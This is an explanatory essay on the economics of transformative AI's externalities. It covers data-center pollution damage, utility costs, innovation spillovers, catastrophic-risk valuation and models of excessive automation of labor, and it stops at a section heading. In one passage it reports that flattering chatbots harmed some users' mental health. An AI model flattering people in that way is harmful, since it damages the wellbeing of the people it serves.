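# The external costs and benefits of transformative AI: security, work, catastrophic risk and health

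## What an externality is and how its size is estimated

An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect and for which nobody pays or receives compensation. A company that builds an AI system and a customer who pays for it each weigh their own gains against their own spending, but the system also affects other people. A data center's neighbors can breathe exhaust from its generators, criminals can attack a hospital with AI-written code, and a child can avoid a disease because an AI-designed vaccine protected the rest of the class. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people now do. Almost all measurements to date concern AI that falls short of this, so any figure for transformative AI involves some extrapolation.

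### Private cost, social cost and a tax on the difference

The idea goes back to *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), by the English economist Arthur Pigou. In Pigou's basic case, person A serves person B for pay and incidentally helps or harms other people. A cannot charge those who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot make A compensate them. Factory smoke damages buildings and adds to the town's laundry bills, but the factory pays for neither. A lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll, and a lamp at a private door lights the street. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important case, because much of its value goes to the public rather than to the people who paid for it. Without intervention, people do too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what helps them. Pigou proposed taxing the harmful activities and subsidizing the helpful ones.

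A Pigouvian tax equals the external cost of one more unit of an activity. Electricity for data centers is one example. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that US data centers used about 250 terawatt hours in 2025 and that the pollution from generating this power did $24.6 billion of damage, or about $98 per megawatt hour. Commercial customers paid roughly $130 per megawatt hour on average. If a computing job needs one megawatt hour and is worth $150 to a company, then without a tax the company runs the job and gains $20, other people lose $98, and society is $78 worse off. With a $98 tax, the job costs $228 and the company drops it. The company would still run a job worth $400, as it should, because the job's value exceeds its full cost, including the pollution damage. The tax leads to the right decision on both jobs whether or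 not the government gives the revenue to the people harmed by the pollution.

The $98 is only a rough guide to the right tax rate. It is an average, and Muller assigns each data center the average emissions of its grid region, while the correct tax depends on which power plant meets the extra demand. The rate also depends on the value given to carbon emissions, because about 80 percent of the damage comes from greenhouse gases, which Muller values at about $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. At $50 a ton, total damage falls to $9.9 billion and the tax to about $40.

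### Waste and transfers

An outsider's loss is not always a loss to society. Suppose a new process cuts the price of a product from $10 to $7 while sales stay at 1,000 units. The old producers lose $3,000, and their customers gain the same amount. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect on outsiders that works only through prices or wages. In a well-functioning market, it moves income between people without wasting it. Pigou considered it a fallacy to count such losses as social costs. By the reasoning he rejected, railways would have had to compensate canals, and towns could have kept out electric light to protect their gasworks. Buyers' gains still offset owners' losses when new machines put old ones out of use. A new machine takes over a unit of output only at a price so low that the old machine would have earned nothing on it, so the buyer gains all that the old machine's owner loses.

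Pigou was writing about machines, though, and unlike an idle machine, a worker who loses a job has to find another. The worker may spend months producing nothing, which is a real waste, and the government collects less tax while paying out more in support. Faivre and Cen (2026) make a similar distinction in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They write that large-scale "labor substitution is not itself an externality", but that it may produce wider spillovers, such as lost payroll tax and skills that lose their value in many occupations at once. Evidence is therefore needed to determine how much of the harm to workers is waste and how much is transfer.

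A loss that counts as a transfer can still be unfair. A policy passes the standard benefit-cost test if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even if they never do. A translator who loses half her income to machine translation gets no share of her former clients' savings. That may be a good reason to help her, for instance through taxes and benefits, but it does not show that there is too much machine translation.

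Household electricity bills reflect both kinds of effect. When data centers bid up the price of power, households lose and the owners of power plants gain, which is largely a transfer. But a utility may also build lines and plants for data centers that then use less power than it expected. This wastes real resources, and regulators may let the utility spread the cost over all its customers, including those outside the deal. Faivre and Cen treat both effects together as signs of an externality. The Ohio rule they describe is meant to address the waste by requiring large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

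### Benefits that buyers pay for and benefits that spill over

Benefits can also be either private or external. A firm that pays $50,000 for an AI service and saves $200,000 has gained $150,000. That gain is private, and it already gave the firm a reason to buy. A patient who values a drug at far more than its price also gains privately by buying it. If the drug also stops the patient from infecting others, or if rival laboratories learn from the research behind it, those benefits are external because they go to people who paid nothing for them.

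The distinction matters because writers on AI often compare its external harms with its total gains. That comparison helps show whether society is better off with AI than without it. But an industry can benefit society overall and still pollute too much, because whether the market produces too much or too little of something depends only on its external harms and benefits.

Making a product safer can also benefit people who didn't buy it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who bought the car. A carmaker earns nothing from protecting pedestrians, so it has too little reason to spend money on their safety. The same is true of AI developers, and competition can make this worse if each company fears that careful testing will make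 it lose the lead. This pressure is weaker if being first brings little advantage. Askell and colleagues model companies as caring only about profit, but they intend this as a worst case and do not find it plausible.

### Measuring lives, risks and the future

To compare a death with a lost wage, economists need a common unit, usually money. The value of a statistical life is the amount people would give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to escape certain death. Researchers infer the value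 from surveys and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

Muller values a statistical life at $10 million, a common round number that is now on the low side. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The practice has recently become contentious in the United States. In a January 2026 rule on stationary combustion turbines, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency said its earlier estimates had given a false sense of precision. A spokesperson told Axios that leaving out the money value did not mean ignoring the health effects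 (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). The research institute Resources for the Future disputes the decision in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Uncertainty seems a better reason to publish a range than to publish nothing, since readers can easily mistake a missing value for zero. The change matters for AI because some data centers run on their own gas turbines. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) traces a cross-state pollution hotspot to one such site.

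For harms that may never happen, the usual measure is expected loss: the probability of the event multiplied by its size. If an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill a million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss for that year is 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion at $10 million each. If the chance is 1 in 100, the loss is $100 billion, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the loss is $1 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on a probability for which there is no track record. Expected loss also treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a certain loss of the same average size, although many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster. The value of a statistical life, here $10 million, comes from small risks to individuals, so it is far from clear that it still means anything when the event would kill everyone.

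Discounting converts future costs and benefits into present values. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*: at 7 percent a year, a cost of $200 million that begins in 2025 counts as $187 million in 2024 terms. The choice of rate hardly matters over one year, but over fifty it can determine whether the benefits exceed the costs. A benefit of $1 billion fifty years away is worth about $372 million today at 2 percent, $228 million at 3 percent and $34 million at 7 percent. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the US government's guide to regulatory analysis, lowered the default rate from 3 percent to 2, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes. The White House budget office withdrew that version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A lower rate gives more weight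 to both catastrophes and cures that lie far in the future.

### Gross external damages and the damage ratio

Pollution is the externality with the most developed accounts. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (2011), Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus value pollution the way national accountants value output, by multiplying a price by a quantity. The quantity is the tons that an industry emits at each place, and the price is the damage that one more ton does there. The total is called the industry's gross external damages because it does not subtract what the industry pays to clean up its emissions or to buy pollution permits.

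Muller's estimate for data centers, for example, starts by multiplying the electricity use of about 2,800 facilities by the emission rates of their local grids. Muller then uses an air-quality model to estimate the resulting concentration of fine particles in each county, and health research to estimate the extra deaths. Muller prices the deaths with the value of a statistical life and adds the climate damage. The total ranges from about $10 billion to $33 billion, depending on the assumptions about health effects, carbon and how hard the facilities run.

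An industry's damage ratio is its damages divided by its value added (its sales minus what it buys from other industries). The ratio is about 5 percent for US data centers. A ratio above 100 percent means that the damage exceeds the industry's contribution to GDP. Muller and colleagues say this shows that the industry pollutes too much, not that it should be closed. If the industry had to pay for the damage, it would pollute less and, in most conditions, produce less and charge higher prices.

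The ratio of external cost to value added leaves out two things that matter for AI. Muller points out that value added excludes benefits that spill over to others, so the ratio compares an external cost with a mostly private benefit. The ratio also includes only harms that someone has given a monetary value. A low ratio for air pollution and carbon suggests that those harms are small relative to value added, but it doesn't measure the harm from lost jobs or catastrophe.

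### Which effects of AI are external

Faivre and Cen give a useful starting list of eight harms: demand for electricity and water, the replacement of workers, environmental damage, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. For each harm, they explain why it may fall on outsiders and why it is hard to measure. Under catastrophic risk they include fear and the cost of precautions, which people bear even if the disaster never comes.

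The list includes some harms that the strict definition excludes. If someone pays for a chatbot and gets a false answer, that is a problem between buyer and seller, and it becomes an externality when the answer misleads someone else. A larger problem is that the list leaves out all benefits to outsiders, such as medical knowledge and better defenses against hackers, because Faivre and Cen say they use "externality" only for harms.

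It also has no entry for the loss of human skills. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models how people who hand their reasoning to AI gradually lose the ability to check it. They bear much of that loss themselves, but some of it falls on others, because people who rely on the same systems make the same mistakes at the same time, and fewer people remain who can catch them. Meng proposes a Pigouvian tax on AI use. So far this is theory, and it depends on assumptions, such as that people learn less when AI does the work.

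With the benefits and skills added, the main candidates are these:

| Effect | Who bears or receives it | Truly external? | How measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Victims of AI-assisted attacks; people whose software gets safer | Yes, in both directions | Past losses partly; future misuse poorly |
| Labor | Displaced workers, people who never get hired, public budgets | Partly: lower wages are mostly a transfer, while idle time is waste and lost tax falls on the public | Jobs and wages well; AI's share of the change poorly |
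| Catastrophe | Everyone alive, and future generations | Almost entirely: a developer can lose no more than it owns | Very poorly |
| Health | Patients, people spared infection, later researchers | Partly: treatment that patients pay for is private, shared knowledge is not | Well once a treatment exists; AI's contribution to it poorly |
| Pollution | People downwind, and future generations | Yes, unless a tax or permit already covers it | Best of all, though sensitive to the price of carbon |
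| Local utility prices | Households and firms on the same grid or water supply | Partly: higher prices are mostly a transfer, unused capacity is waste | Bills easily; AI's share of them with difficulty |
| Information | Readers, platforms and institutions that must check what is true | Yes, for people who did not use the tool | Poorly |
| Skills | Mostly the users, and those who rely on their judgment | Mostly private, with a possible shared part | Hardly at all so far |

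People who broadly accept these definitions reach four different conclusions about AI. The first is that its external costs are like those of earlier industries and small compared with its gains. The second is that the main cost falls on workers, which depends on how much harm they have suffered and how much of it is waste. The third is that the risk of catastrophe outweighs everything else. The economist Charles Jones has explored this position with a model of how much to spend on reducing that risk. The fourth is that AI will save so many lives through better medicine that delay is the larger cost, which depends on how big the health gains are and who receives them. People who hold these views also disagree about whether AI makes other people more or less secure, how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can estimate it, and how to weigh a small chance of extinction against gains that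 are much more likely.

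## The view that AI's external costs are ordinary and small beside its gains

People who hold this view would judge AI the way economists judge cement or air travel. They would count the harm to outsiders, charge for it where possible, and otherwise let the industry grow. The best-known case for treating AI this way is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it. They put electricity and the internet in the same class, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

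### Why adoption might be slow

Before AI can change an economy, researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to adjust. Each stage takes time, and a more capable model mainly speeds up the first. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until they rearranged the factory around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. Since AI's benefits and harms come only when people use it, workers would have time to change jobs, and regulators could see many harms before they became widespread.

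Early figures on use were consistent with this view. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that accompanies the essay, cites estimates that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labor productivity would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. In September 2025 the pair's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, reported that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users turned to its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Few people had changed their habits, even though hundreds of millions had access. These numbers are now old, though, and low early use is weak evidence about how fast use will grow.

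AI research may be an exception. A laboratory can use a new model on its own code the same day, without persuading customers or waiting for laws. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 the newsletter described the field as nowhere close to that, but conceded that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan (2026), in the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, took the possibility more seriously. The keynote defended the framework "unless and until" recursive self-improvement occurs, but still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that there are speed limits on its progress.

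Slow adoption also does little to stop criminals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to change. They are confident about misuse for a separate reason, that society can strengthen its defenses, so someone can accept their view of the economy and still reject their view of safety.

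### What the electricity costs other people

Pollution from power plants is the external cost of AI that economists can measure best. Muller estimates each data center's electricity use with a simple product:

electricity in megawatt hours = computing power in megawatts × overhead × 8,760 hours × load factor

The overhead is the building's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, and it mostly reflects cooling. The load factor is the share of capacity in use, and Muller's default is 55 percent. At that load factor, a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and an overhead of 1.3 would use about 626,000 megawatt hours a year. The total for 2025, about 250 terawatt hours, was 5 to 6 percent of US generation.

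Once the air-quality model has estimated the rise in fine particles in each county, a formula from health research turns it into deaths in each age group:

extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − 1/e^(β × increase in particles))

Here β measures how strongly death rates respond to particles. Suppose that one extra microgram per cubic meter raises the death rate by 0.6 percent, and that data centers raise the concentration by a hundredth of a microgram per cubic meter in a county of one million people, where 10,000 die each year. The formula gives 0.6 extra deaths a year, or $6 million of damage at $10 million per death. Because the damage grows with the number of people exposed, a tiny change in the air over Houston or Chicago can cost more than a large change where few people live.

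The health damage comes to $4.6 billion a year, equivalent to about 460 deaths. Greenhouse gases add $20 billion, which at $190 a ton implies roughly 105 million tons of carbon dioxide. *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026), in *Fortune*, describes the full $25 billion as health costs, which overstates them more than fivefold.

Muller's range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time. The low end reflects the $50 carbon price. A load factor of 75 percent gives $33.6 billion, and a stronger link between particles and deaths gives $30.7 billion. Using both of these high values together, the damage would be about $42 billion, so the range does not cover the worst case.

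Even damage of $42 billion would be only about 8 percent of the industry's value added of $544 billion, whereas coal-fired power has done more damage than it added in value. In North Dakota, however, the damage is more than five times the industry's value added, and in Wyoming it is about twice. California records 37 percent of the industry's value added and only 2 percent of its damage. Part of this contrast probably comes from how value is recorded, since the servers can be in one state and the programmers and profits in another.

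Muller's method also assumes that every site draws ordinary grid power, so it can miss pollution from sites that run their own generators. Bove reports that a study commissioned by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a regional nonprofit, put the health damage from one such data center in northern Virginia at $53 million to $99 million a year. Muller estimates the air pollution damage from all of Virginia's data centers at $869 million, so if the study is right, a few sites like this would noticeably raise the state's total.

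Muller uses an estimate that AI accounts for 15 percent of data centers' energy use, which implies that AI causes $3.7 billion of damage a year, less than the $5.2 billion from cryptocurrency mining. AI's share could rise quickly because planned data centers, many of them for AI, would add $20.8 billion of damage. Muller compares AI's damage with several possible gains in GDP. The last column below is an extreme case in which all the planned data centers serve AI and today's grids do not get cleaner.

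| If AI adds this much to US GDP | Yearly gain, roughly | AI's damage today as a share of the gain | Share if every planned data center served AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $31 billion | 12 percent | 80 percent |
| 0.5 percent | $150 billion | 2.4 percent | 16 percent |
| 1 percent | $310 billion | about 1 percent | 8 percent |

The gains are assumed, not measured, but adding about 0.012 percent to GDP would be enough to offset AI's current pollution damage. The least favorable combination in the table is unlikely, since companies would hardly build so many data centers for a technology that adds only 0.1 percent to GDP.

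A gain forty times the damage is a good reason to keep the data centers, but not to let them pollute for free. In six of the ten states where data centers do the most damage, the damage per megawatt hour exceeds the commercial price of the electricity. In Iowa the damage is $152 and the price is $110. Yet many states subsidize data centers. At least ten lose more than $100 million a year through tax breaks, according to figures from the advocacy group Good Jobs First that Bove reports. Someone who wants to treat AI like any other industry should want to replace those breaks with a charge for pollution.

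### Higher utility bills in Ohio

Rising local electricity bills cause more anger than distant climate damage, but it is harder to say how much of the increase is an external cost. AEP Ohio, a utility in the state's data center corridor, told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025. Faivre and Cen attribute this partly to rising demand from data centers.

Suppose $20 of the $27 came from a higher price for power and $7 from new lines. If the $20 goes to the owners of existing power plants for electricity they would have produced anyway, it is a transfer. The $7 pays for steel, land and labor. If data centers need the lines and households pay for them, households are bearing a cost that the data centers cause.

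Ohio's 85 percent rule deals with capacity that data centers reserve but do not use. If a company reserved 100 megawatts, used 60 and paid only for what it used, other customers could end up covering the cost of the remaining 40. Under the rule the company pays for 85, so other customers could be left covering only 15. The rule does little about the higher price of power. On the view that AI's external costs are ordinary, it shouldn't, because a higher price signals that power has become scarcer. A state that wants to protect poor households from the higher price can help them directly.

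In Mounk's (2026) interview *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, Masley, who writes about AI safety and data centers, says fears about AI's water use are overblown. That may be true for the country as a whole without being true for every town. Faivre and Cen cite accounts from communities near data centers where changes in water pressure could interrupt the supply, and they note that local taxpayers often finance the upgrades. Losing water harms a household even if its bill doesn't rise. A charge for water use could encourage data centers to switch to recycled water, though it would help most where water is scarce.

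### The gains that innovators do not keep

The case for AI is stronger if its benefits also reach people outside the transaction. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got most of the rest. If AI followed that average, every $10 billion of profit above a normal return would come with $490 billion of gains to everyone else.

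Most of that $490 billion, however, would be private gains to customers rather than external benefits. The figure matters more when a company decides how much to spend on research, because the company ignores gains it cannot keep. Nordhaus's result is therefore a much stronger argument for supporting research than for subsidizing every use of AI.

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), estimate the return to research by imagining that a country stops all of it for one year. The country saves the money but loses a year of growth, and its income stays lower from then on. If growth is 1.8 percent a year and all of it comes from research, the loss is 1.8 percent of GDP every year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, these losses add up to 36 percent of one year's GDP. If research costs 2.7 percent of GDP, each dollar spent on it returns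 about $13. When Jones and Summers also allow for delays and for the investment needed to put ideas to use, the benefits are still several times the cost.

If AI research were like average research, the country would have too little of it, and a tax that slowed it could easily cost more than the pollution the tax prevented. But a pollution tax need not slow research much, because companies can also respond by buying cleaner power. AI research might even benefit the country more than average research does, because AI can help with other research.

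The average return on research may not carry over to AI. An extra dollar may return less than the average dollar. If five companies are racing toward the same model, the fifth company's spending may bring the discovery forward by only a few months. Much of the money in AI also goes to chips and buildings, which earn more ordinary returns than ideas do.

Innovators might also keep far more than 2 percent of the gains if a few companies hold scarce chips and data. But Kapoor and Narayanan note in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that copying is fast and that users will keep most of the value. The same copying also gives criminals access to the technology.

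Slow adoption also reduces the present value of the benefits. If the growth in the Jones and Summers example arrived twenty years late, the return on a dollar would fall from about $13 to $5 at the same discount rate. That is still a good return, but people who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy should not cite the $13 figure without adjusting it for the delay.

Finally, both estimates describe how much past innovation raised output, using economic statistics that do not subtract most harms to outsiders. They therefore cannot show that AI's external benefits exceed its external costs.

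### Harms that nobody has priced

The same gap is the main objection to this approach. Using Muller's 2.4 percent as a summary of AI's external costs counts lost privacy, hospitals shut down by hackers and the chance of an engineered epidemic as zero. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Thompson (2026), discusses whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but not about danger, because AI can develop abilities its makers did not foresee.

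Part of their answer is that people are bad at predicting which harms will appear. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, points out that AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people expected, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers. This is a good reason to distrust any particular forecast, but not to expect the unpriced harms to be small, because the mental health harm was one that nobody had counted.

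They also argue that acting on feared harms has drawbacks. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals, as it sometimes does. But it also became the basis of online banking and shopping, which strict controls could have held back. Limits on AI models would burden their makers and honest users as well as criminals, and might delay dangerous abilities by only a few months.

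Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. Companies can pay people to report software flaws, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and because defenders had them too, the tools became a standard part of defense. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet attacks upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now, and that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming.

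The AI-assisted epidemic in the earlier example has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and an expected loss of $10 billion a year, which would leave most of a $150 billion gain intact. If the yearly chance were about 1 in 67, the expected loss would roughly equal the whole gain. The ordinary view can therefore hold even with considerable uncounted risk, but only if that risk is well below this level, and pollution accounts do not measure it.

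The cost of resilience should also count among AI's external costs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, but by Pigou's reasoning this is a drawback. A hospital that hires more security staff because AI has made attacks cheaper is paying for a harm that the developer and its customers do not bear. Faivre and Cen propose using a tax on AI to fund oversight, and the same revenue could help pay for the hospital's defenses.

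## The view that the main external cost falls on workers

Suppose a law firm replaces a paralegal who earns $60,000 a year with an AI system that costs $20,000. The firm gains $40,000, or its clients do if competition forces it to cut its fees. The standard objection to counting her lost wage as an external cost is that the loss is a pecuniary effect, like the losses railways caused to canals. If another employer hires her at once at the same salary, she loses nothing and society is $40,000 better off. If the new job pays $45,000, she loses $15,000 a year, but society still gains $25,000.

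The result changes if she cannot find work. In a year without a job she loses $60,000 while the firm gains $40,000, so society is $20,000 worse off, ignoring any value she puts on her free time. Eight months of unemployment would cancel the first year's gain. The AI system keeps saving money in later years, though, so society can still gain overall after a long spell of unemployment if she eventually finds a comparable job.

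The law firm has no reason to make this calculation. It compares the price of the AI system with her wage, but the cost to society of employing her depends on what she would otherwise do with her time. If her wage equals the value of her work elsewhere, the firm's decision is also right for society. To show that displacement is a large external cost, economists have to explain why wages would differ from that value for many workers at once, or why layoffs hurt people other than those who lose their jobs.

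### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A company that replaces staff with AI keeps everything it saves on wages, but its former employees spend less at every company in the sector. If the sector has ten equal companies, each bears 10 percent of the lost demand it causes and its rivals bear the other 90 percent.

In the model, identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. The saving on each task is the wage minus the cost of AI. The demand that the sector loses is:

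lost demand per task = wage × share of lost income that workers do not recover × share of income they spend in the sector

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $50 with AI, so automating it saves $50. Displaced workers recover $40 of each $100 in lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and they would have spent half of the remaining $60 in the sector. The sector therefore loses $30 in demand, and the firm that automates the task bears $3 of that loss.

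Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm automates until this cost uses up its gain from one more task:

share that each firm automates = ($50 − $3) / $100 = 47 percent

share that would maximize the firms' joint profit = ($50 − $30) / $100 = 20 percent

The excess is 27 percentage points. If every firm stopped at 20 percent, profits would average $2 more per task, across all of a firm's tasks, than with no automation. At 47 percent they average $1.65 less than with no automation, so the owners lose along with the workers. Yet a firm that held back alone would give up $50 on each task to avoid a loss of $3, and it would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. An agreement among the firms to automate less would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

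Excess automation grows with the number of firms. A monopolist would bear the whole $30 and automate the right amount, so the model predicts the largest excess in fragmented industries such as customer support, and less where one company dominates. More productive AI also increases the excess, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, even though those gains cancel out when all of them automate.

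### Why Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax

A policy can reduce the excess only if it changes what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task, or how much the layoffs reduce demand. The table applies the model's formulas to the same example.

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Share that maximizes joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| Universal basic income | 47 percent | 20 percent |
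| Tax on profits | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| All profits go to workers | 44.5 percent | 20 percent |
| Half of the firms agree to hold back | 35 percent in those firms, 47 percent in the rest | 20 percent |
| Retraining, so that workers recover $80 of each lost $100 | 49 percent | 40 percent |
| Tax of $27 per automated task | 20 percent | 20 percent |

A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A profits tax takes the same fraction of profit either way, so the more profitable choice stays more profitable. Giving workers shares helps slightly because they spend some of the profits in the sector, but most of that spending goes to other firms. The $27 tax works because it equals the part of the lost demand that falls on rivals. The government could return the revenue to the firms or spend it on retraining and wage insurance, which would reduce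 the lost demand and so the tax firms need to pay.

In this example, retraining that doubles the income workers recover cuts the excess from 27 points to 9, and retraining that lets them recover all of it would eliminate the excess. Yet the paper's March 2026 abstract lists retraining among the policies that cannot eliminate the excess and says that only an automation tax can. A later version of the abstract, quoted by the newsletter Unpopular Front, is more careful and describes the model as one of "a transitioning economy". This limit matters because the excess lasts only until displaced workers find equally well-paid work. Falk and Tsoukalas also say that the effect may be too small to detect if workers find new jobs as fast as AI replaces them.

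### Whether the demand is really lost

Much of the published criticism of the demand argument responds to a cruder version, a Citrini Research essay about a hypothetical scenario in which AI layoffs push US unemployment to 10 percent by 2028. According to Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), the essay leaves out the fact that every dollar of output is income to someone. If labor's share of national income fell from 56 percent to 46, the owners of capital would receive the difference and either spend it or save it, and their savings would finance investment. According to Fortune (2026), the financial firm Citadel made the related point that higher productivity lowers prices, so people can afford more.

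Falk and Tsoukalas allow for owners' spending. If owners spent 60 percent of their profits in the sector, firms in the example would automate 43.5 percent of tasks, still far more than 20 percent. The excess vanishes only as that share approaches 100 percent. No owner spends everything on one industry's products, but a high share is much more plausible for a whole economy, because investment and purchases from every industry count. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model understates the problem, since layoffs reduce spending in other sectors too. But the owners' extra spending also reaches other sectors, so it is not clear that a wider model would find a larger excess.

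The model also adds up wages and profits in dollars without counting the benefit of cheaper goods. In its basic version, a machine produces exactly as much per task as a person, so automation leaves the sector's output unchanged and the fall in spending lowers prices instead. Rival firms lose revenue, but their customers get the same goods for less money, which is again a pecuniary effect. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this accounting understates what consumers gain when AI raises output. Some waste still remains, because firms are paying for machines to do work that idle people could have done.

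Lost demand does more damage when prices adjust slowly, because companies then cut production and lay off still more people. Economic Forces accepts that such spirals sometimes happen, but says falling prices normally limit them and asks for a specific reason to expect otherwise.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, offer one possible reason. They study local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI but can either keep a full team of specialists or replace part of it. The full team is a fixed cost, but it lets the firm charge more and keep more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. For example, a firm with a full team might keep 90 cents of each dollar and pay $400,000 in wages, while an automated firm keeps 70 cents and pays $200,000. With sales of $1.2 million, the firm with the full team earns $680,000 and the automated firm $640,000,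 but if sales fall to $800,000, the automated firm earns more, $360,000 compared with $320,000.

Local wages pay for many of those sales. If every firm keeps its team, the market can stay large enough to support them all. If every firm automates, the market can shrink until no firm can profitably rebuild a team alone. Both outcomes are stable, and firms' expectations can determine which one occurs. In the layoff trap, by contrast, each firm automates too much whatever it expects the others to do, so the tax has to last as long as displaced workers are short of income. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary transfer from automated firms to those with full teams is enough. It costs the government nothing and ends once the teams are back. If too few teams are left, though, rebuilding costs more than it is worth, and the best policy is to let automation continue.

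Their model depends on money leaving the region, mostly as fees to an AI supplier. The supplier's profit is income for people elsewhere, so part of the town's loss is only a transfer from the point of view of the country or the world. The claim that there is waste is easier to defend where local specialists have no other work to go to.

Supporters of basic income have a different objection. An essay published by Forward Future argues that the layoff trap treats basic income as a fixed addition to demand, so it cannot account for people using the money to buy services from other people. The essay cites research on Alaska's yearly dividend to residents, which found no effect on overall employment and a small rise in part-time work. This is evidence that such payments need not discourage work, but it doesn't show that they would make companies automate less. Falk and Tsoukalas say their result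 does not cover every design of basic income.

### Workers who cannot borrow until they find new work

Displacement can waste resources even if total demand holds up. Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2025), start from two ordinary problems. Displaced workers need time to move into new occupations, and they can borrow little in the meantime.

Suppose automation costs a paralegal $30,000 this year but gives her $35,000 two years later, through a better job and cheaper services. If she could borrow at 5 percent, the later gain would be worth about $31,700 today, slightly more than her loss. Without savings or credit, she may have to miss rent payments or take the first poor job on offer, and the later gain does not make up for that. Companies automate too fast because they compare present costs with future profits at market interest rates, as if everyone affected could borrow at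 those rates.

Beraja and Zorzi find that, in their model, slowing automation while workers move to new jobs raises welfare even if the government has no wish to redistribute income. The case for slowing it is weaker where unemployment benefits or wage insurance already support people during the transition, because the result assumes that the government cannot fully make up for workers' limited ability to borrow. The case is also temporary, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reach a similar conclusion about timing in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), where the best tax on robots falls to zero as the displaced generation retires and younger people choose other occupations.

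The argument does not depend on firms losing customers or on prices being slow to fall, so it is more robust than the layoff trap. Evidence of the harm should also be easier to find, because it would appear in the spending and debts of people who have lost their jobs.

### Taxes and wages that favor machines

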